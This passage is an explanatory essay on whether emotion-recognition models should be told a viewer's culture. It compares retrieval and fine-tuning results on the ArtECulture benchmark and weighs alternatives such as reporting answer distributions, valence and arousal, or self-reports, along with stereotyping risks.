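| Gemini, with retrieved cultural knowledge | 60.5% | 65.2% | 43.9% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, told the culture | 57.6% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen, with retrieved cultural knowledge | 58.8% | 63.9% | 44.2% | 55.6% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on the benchmark | 67.2% | 76.9% | 61.6% | 68.5% |

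Naming the culture isn't enough to repair the errors. Gemini scored more than 14 points below the best possible score for a culture-blind model, and retrieval closed less than half of that gap.

Fine-tuned Qwen scored above the ceiling, which it could do only by giving different answers for different groups and often getting the differences right. A model can't predict random disagreement between small groups of annotators for pictures it hasn't seen, so some of the differences between the groups must be systematic.

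A model told the viewer's culture could improve without learning what the moon means in China. If Chinese speakers choose "contentment" more often than the other groups for every kind of picture, the model could gain a lot just by giving that answer more often for Chinese viewers. The main comparison doesn't include a program that always gives each group's most common answer, which would have shown how accurate a model can be using only these overall preferences.

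### Looking up what a crane or a moon evokes

Retrieval means finding relevant information in a store and adding it to the prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. To build the store, the team had Gemini list the notable things in each training picture, such as a crane or a full moon. For each concept and each group, the team then calculated

share of emotion e = (pictures with the concept that the group labeled e) ÷ (all pictures with the concept)

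If 50 training pictures contained a full moon and the Chinese label was "sadness" for 30 of them, sadness would have a share of 60%. The store records the most common emotion for each concept, with reasons Gemini wrote to explain it. Two other models read only the reasons and guessed the emotion. Native speakers reviewed every entry that either model got wrong. This left 8,439 entries.

The model lists what a new picture shows and looks up each item in the entries for the relevant group. If an item has no exact match, the model uses the most similar concept, provided it is similar enough. It reads the entries before it answers.

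The emotions in the store come from real viewers' choices, but the reasons don't. The check showed that other models could identify the right emotion from the reasons, but it didn't show that Chinese viewers feel sad for those reasons.

The team also deliberately gave Qwen the wrong information. The correct entries raised its overall accuracy by 10.9 points, but entries from another culture raised it by 5.3 and random entries by 4.6. The team suggests that any entries push the model towards emotions that are common in the benchmark. Having the right culture's entries therefore adds closer to 5.5 points than to 11.

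Changing the prompt's language also helped for Chinese viewers. Without retrieval, Qwen's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 49.6% when the team asked about them in English instead of Chinese.

### What fine-tuning cost

Fine-tuning trains the model itself on the viewers' labels and explanations. It made the predictions more accurate but the explanations worse. Native speakers compared Qwen's explanations for 100 pictures before and after fine-tuning. In Chinese, they preferred the original in 76% of comparisons and the fine-tuned version in 13%. The split was 68% to 26% in Arabic and 59% to 16% in English, and the rest were ties. With retrieval, they preferred the new explanations somewhat more often in Chinese and Arabic, and slightly less often in English.

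Fine-tuning shortened the open models' explanations from an average of 30.5 words to 15.1. The team thinks this happened because each picture came with several explanations, so the models learned to write something vague enough to fit them all. The models may also have copied the short answers of paid annotators. A user would get a better guess but less help in judging whether to believe it.

The team then tried both methods on the image items in CEDAR, Dai and colleagues' test of culturally divisive situations. Qwen's average accuracy in English, Chinese and Arabic was 28.7%. Retrieval raised it to 32.3%, although accuracy in English fell from 44.5% to 37.5%. Fine-tuning raised the average to 42.5% and improved accuracy in all three languages.

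The team concludes that the fine-tuned model learned cultural knowledge that transfers, but some of the improvement may come from the model simply answering "contentment" more often. Models give that answer too rarely on CEDAR's image items, so learning from art viewers to give it more often would raise the score even if the model knew no more about any culture. The original model scored just 13.8% in Chinese, which left plenty of room for such a gain.

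### What the other remedies concede

Developers can use several alternatives instead of a culture label or alongside one. With each, they give up part of the claim that a system can name what a person feels.

| Remedy | What the developer concedes | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model the culture | The same input can have different right answers | Differences between people in one culture |
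| Report the spread of answers | People in one culture disagree | Which answer fits this person |
| Accept any word, or test statements | A fixed list excludes reasonable answers | Who decides what is reasonable |
| Report only valence and arousal | Finer categories aren't reliable enough | Telling fear from anger |
| Report only facial movements | The face alone doesn't reveal the feeling | Anything about feelings |
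| Add context | A face or voice alone is too little | Reading the context as local people would |
| Ask the person | Inference is a poor substitute for a report | People who are absent or have reason to lie |

A system could report that about 70% of Chinese viewers would find a painting sad, instead of calling the painting sad. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this suits classifiers, which already produce a probability for each label, and that the spread of annotators' answers is a better target for those probabilities than a single label. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) extends the method to texts that express several emotions and to ratings of each emotion's intensity.

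Models don't reproduce the spread of human raters' labels well unless they train on it. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, asked four models to label each of 2,000 comments from GoEmotions 40 times, then compared how often each model chose each emotion with how often the human raters did. On a scale where 0 means identical proportions and 1 means no overlap, the models' average distance from the raters was between 0.45 and 0.59. A much smaller model trained on GoEmotions scored 0.30, although it may have seen many of the 2,000 comments during training. Adjusting the four models' answers afterwards reduced their distance by 14% at most.

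Even a model that matched GoEmotions' raters perfectly would reproduce only the pattern of disagreement among that group of English speakers in India. Americans or Nigerians may disagree in different ways.

Open-vocabulary systems can name any emotion, so they don't have to label a state like *liget* as "anger". *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models on open-vocabulary emotion recognition. But a scorer still has to decide whether "gloomy" counts as "sad", and across languages that decision brings back the problems of translation.

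Another option is to have models judge statements, which can mention any emotion and still have a yes-or-no answer. *Customizing Visual Emotion Evaluation for MLLMs* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 3,086 pictures, each with one statement about the emotions it might evoke. Some statements describe a scene around the picture, and others describe a particular viewer and what that viewer would tend to feel. The follow-up, *MVEI & EmObserver* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found that the best general-purpose model judged 82% of the statements correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged 79% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and people averaged 92% on a sample of 300.

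The statements about viewers are a poor test of culture, though they seem the most relevant to it. Models invented the viewers, and five graduate students checked whether each statement was right. Nobody asked people like those viewers what they felt. A model could score well by sharing the students' stereotypes, and the 2025 paper warns that the invented viewers may reflect stereotypes too.

In the 2025 paper, ordinary fine-tuning improved one model's accuracy on these statements by only 4.8 points, to 71%, which the team took as a sign of a more fundamental limitation. A year later, the team's specially trained model reached 86%, close to the human average of 90%. But that model was trained on statements generated by the same automated process, so it may have learned the patterns in how fictional viewers are generated more than how real viewers differ.

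*ESC* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, justifies using valence and arousal on the grounds that all the main theories of emotion treat them as fundamental. Reporting only these two, instead of specific emotions, is therefore a sensible compromise, but cultures can differ on valence too. Sadness and contentment have opposite valence, so a system that reported only "pleasant" or "unpleasant" would still be wrong about either the Chinese or the English viewers of the moon picture.

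Arousal is also hard for models to judge. Inoshita and colleagues found that four models' ratings of English sentences correlated with people's at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence, but only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal. Ries and colleagues also found valence easier than arousal to recover from models' internal activity. In Qwen3, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, both were about as recoverable in Mandarin as in French and Spanish. In Ministral 3, whose training emphasized European languages, they were less recoverable in Mandarin. An arousal score may therefore be less reliable in some languages than in others.

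*SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026), which describes a multilingual competition in rating valence and arousal, cautions that people in different cultures may interpret the scales differently. The organizers gave native speakers of every language the same nine-point scales and guidelines, but left it to future work to test whether a 7 means the same thing in each language.

Reporting only facial movements avoids these problems, though most customers for emotion inference would find such reports useless. A product that reports "brows lowered" can be wrong about the brows, but it doesn't infer anger from them.

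Han and colleagues got the best results by combining sound, video and text, with video contributing the most. People in the statement test also scored highest, at 95%, on statements that described a scene. Neither study compared cultures, so we don't know whether adding context narrows the gaps between them. It might sometimes widen them. Interpreting emotion at a funeral, for example, still requires information about whether people there are expected to weep or stay composed.

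In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 American social media users labeled the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Other people and five models then labeled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 1 would be perfect. The models had an F1 score of 0.40. Annotators of the writer's own age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed from the writer on at least two of these scored 0.28.

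The team also tried telling the models each writer's age, gender and race. The effect was statistically significant but tiny, and the median F1 score stayed at 0.40. All the writers lived in the United States, so this is weak evidence about whether telling a model someone's culture would help. But it suggests that knowing a writer's demographic group may not reveal much about what they felt while writing.

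Writers' own labels have problems too, since some writers called their posts "neutral" despite obvious emotional language. But a music app could ask listeners whether a song made them happy, and they would have little reason to lie. Employees might have a reason to lie if their boss used software to ask whether a meeting made them happy.

### When a nationality becomes a stereotype

Constructionists would object that a culture label repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale, because the model would give one answer for all Chinese people instead of one for everybody. In *ArtECulture*, the majority emotion received an average of 71% of the English votes, 76% of the Chinese and 70% of the Arabic. Even a model that always predicted each culture's majority emotion would be wrong about more than a quarter of individual viewers, although the pictures were selected because people agreed about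 them.

The groups are also narrower than their names imply. Among the viewers the team recruited for its new artworks, 69% of English speakers lived in the United Kingdom and 74% of Arabic speakers lived in Egypt, so a Moroccan user would get answers based largely on what Egyptians felt.

Emotional responses also depend on the situation. A woman in Shanghai might find the moon picture sad in the week after a funeral and comforting during a family festival. Telling the model she is Chinese can't help it distinguish these responses, because her culture is the same both times.

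A model that relies too much on the label may also exaggerate real differences. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman and colleagues had four models answer as people from 110 countries and name the main emotion they would feel during 7,665 events from the ISEAR student survey. Although the events were the same for every country, the models chose shame more often for the Asia-Pacific region, and fear and joy more often for Africa. For an argument with a spouse about a new house, Meta's Llama 3.2 answered "shame" as a Chinese person, citing Confucian family values, and "anxiety" as an American, citing worry about the relationship.

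The models chose shame more often but still often failed to recognize it. When they had to pick from the survey's seven emotions, they identified only 34% of the events in which Chinese students had reported shame, compared with 65% for students in Malawi. The survey can't show whether the models overestimate how often Chinese people feel ashamed, because it asked students in every country for examples of every emotion. The results show that nationality affects the models' answers, but they don't show how large that effect should be.

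Data from real viewers reduces the risk of stereotyping but doesn't remove it. *ArtECulture* calculated the full distribution of emotions for each concept, then stored only the most common one. If 60% of moon pictures had the Chinese label "sadness", the entry would contain only "sadness", and the model would get no information about the other 40%. Storing the percentages would be an easy improvement. The paper also lists labels that preserve disagreement within each group as future work.

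### A shared core with local adjustments

A universalist could accept most of these criticisms and still think the remedy is basically right. On this view, a model should learn what people everywhere have in common, then make small corrections for local display rules, accents and vocabulary.

*Beyond Universality* describes a face-reading system that, roughly, uses average facial movements to adjust how a neural network represents a face. The team calculated these averages for four groups (African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian) by measuring 20 facial movements in videos. On an existing video dataset, the unadjusted network found 53.1% of the examples of each expression, averaged over seven expressions. A single adjustment based on the average of all four groups raised this to 58.9%, and separate adjustments for each group raised it to 63.9%.

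The shared adjustment helped slightly more than the separate ones added, but this may not support the universalist. The shared adjustment also gave the network extra numbers to tune, which could have helped even if people's faces had nothing in common. In a related test on the team's own videos, separate adjustments improved the score by 2.8 points when they started from random numbers and by 7.5 points when they started from the measured movements.

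Two annotators and a computer program sorted people into the four groups by how they looked, so the groups aren't cultures. The answers counted as correct were annotators' labels, not people's own reports of what they felt.

Constructionists could reply that a model needs so many local adjustments that calling the rest a "core" is misleading. The two sides could test this by measuring how many local labels a model needs. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy for Arabic speakers from 38% to 62%, using about 24,000 Arabic labels along with those from the other two groups. If a model trained only on English and Chinese labels could do nearly as well after seeing a few hundred Arabic ones, a shared core with local adjustments would accurately describe what it had learned. If it needed nearly all 24,000, and then thousands more for Moroccans, the constructionists would have the better case.
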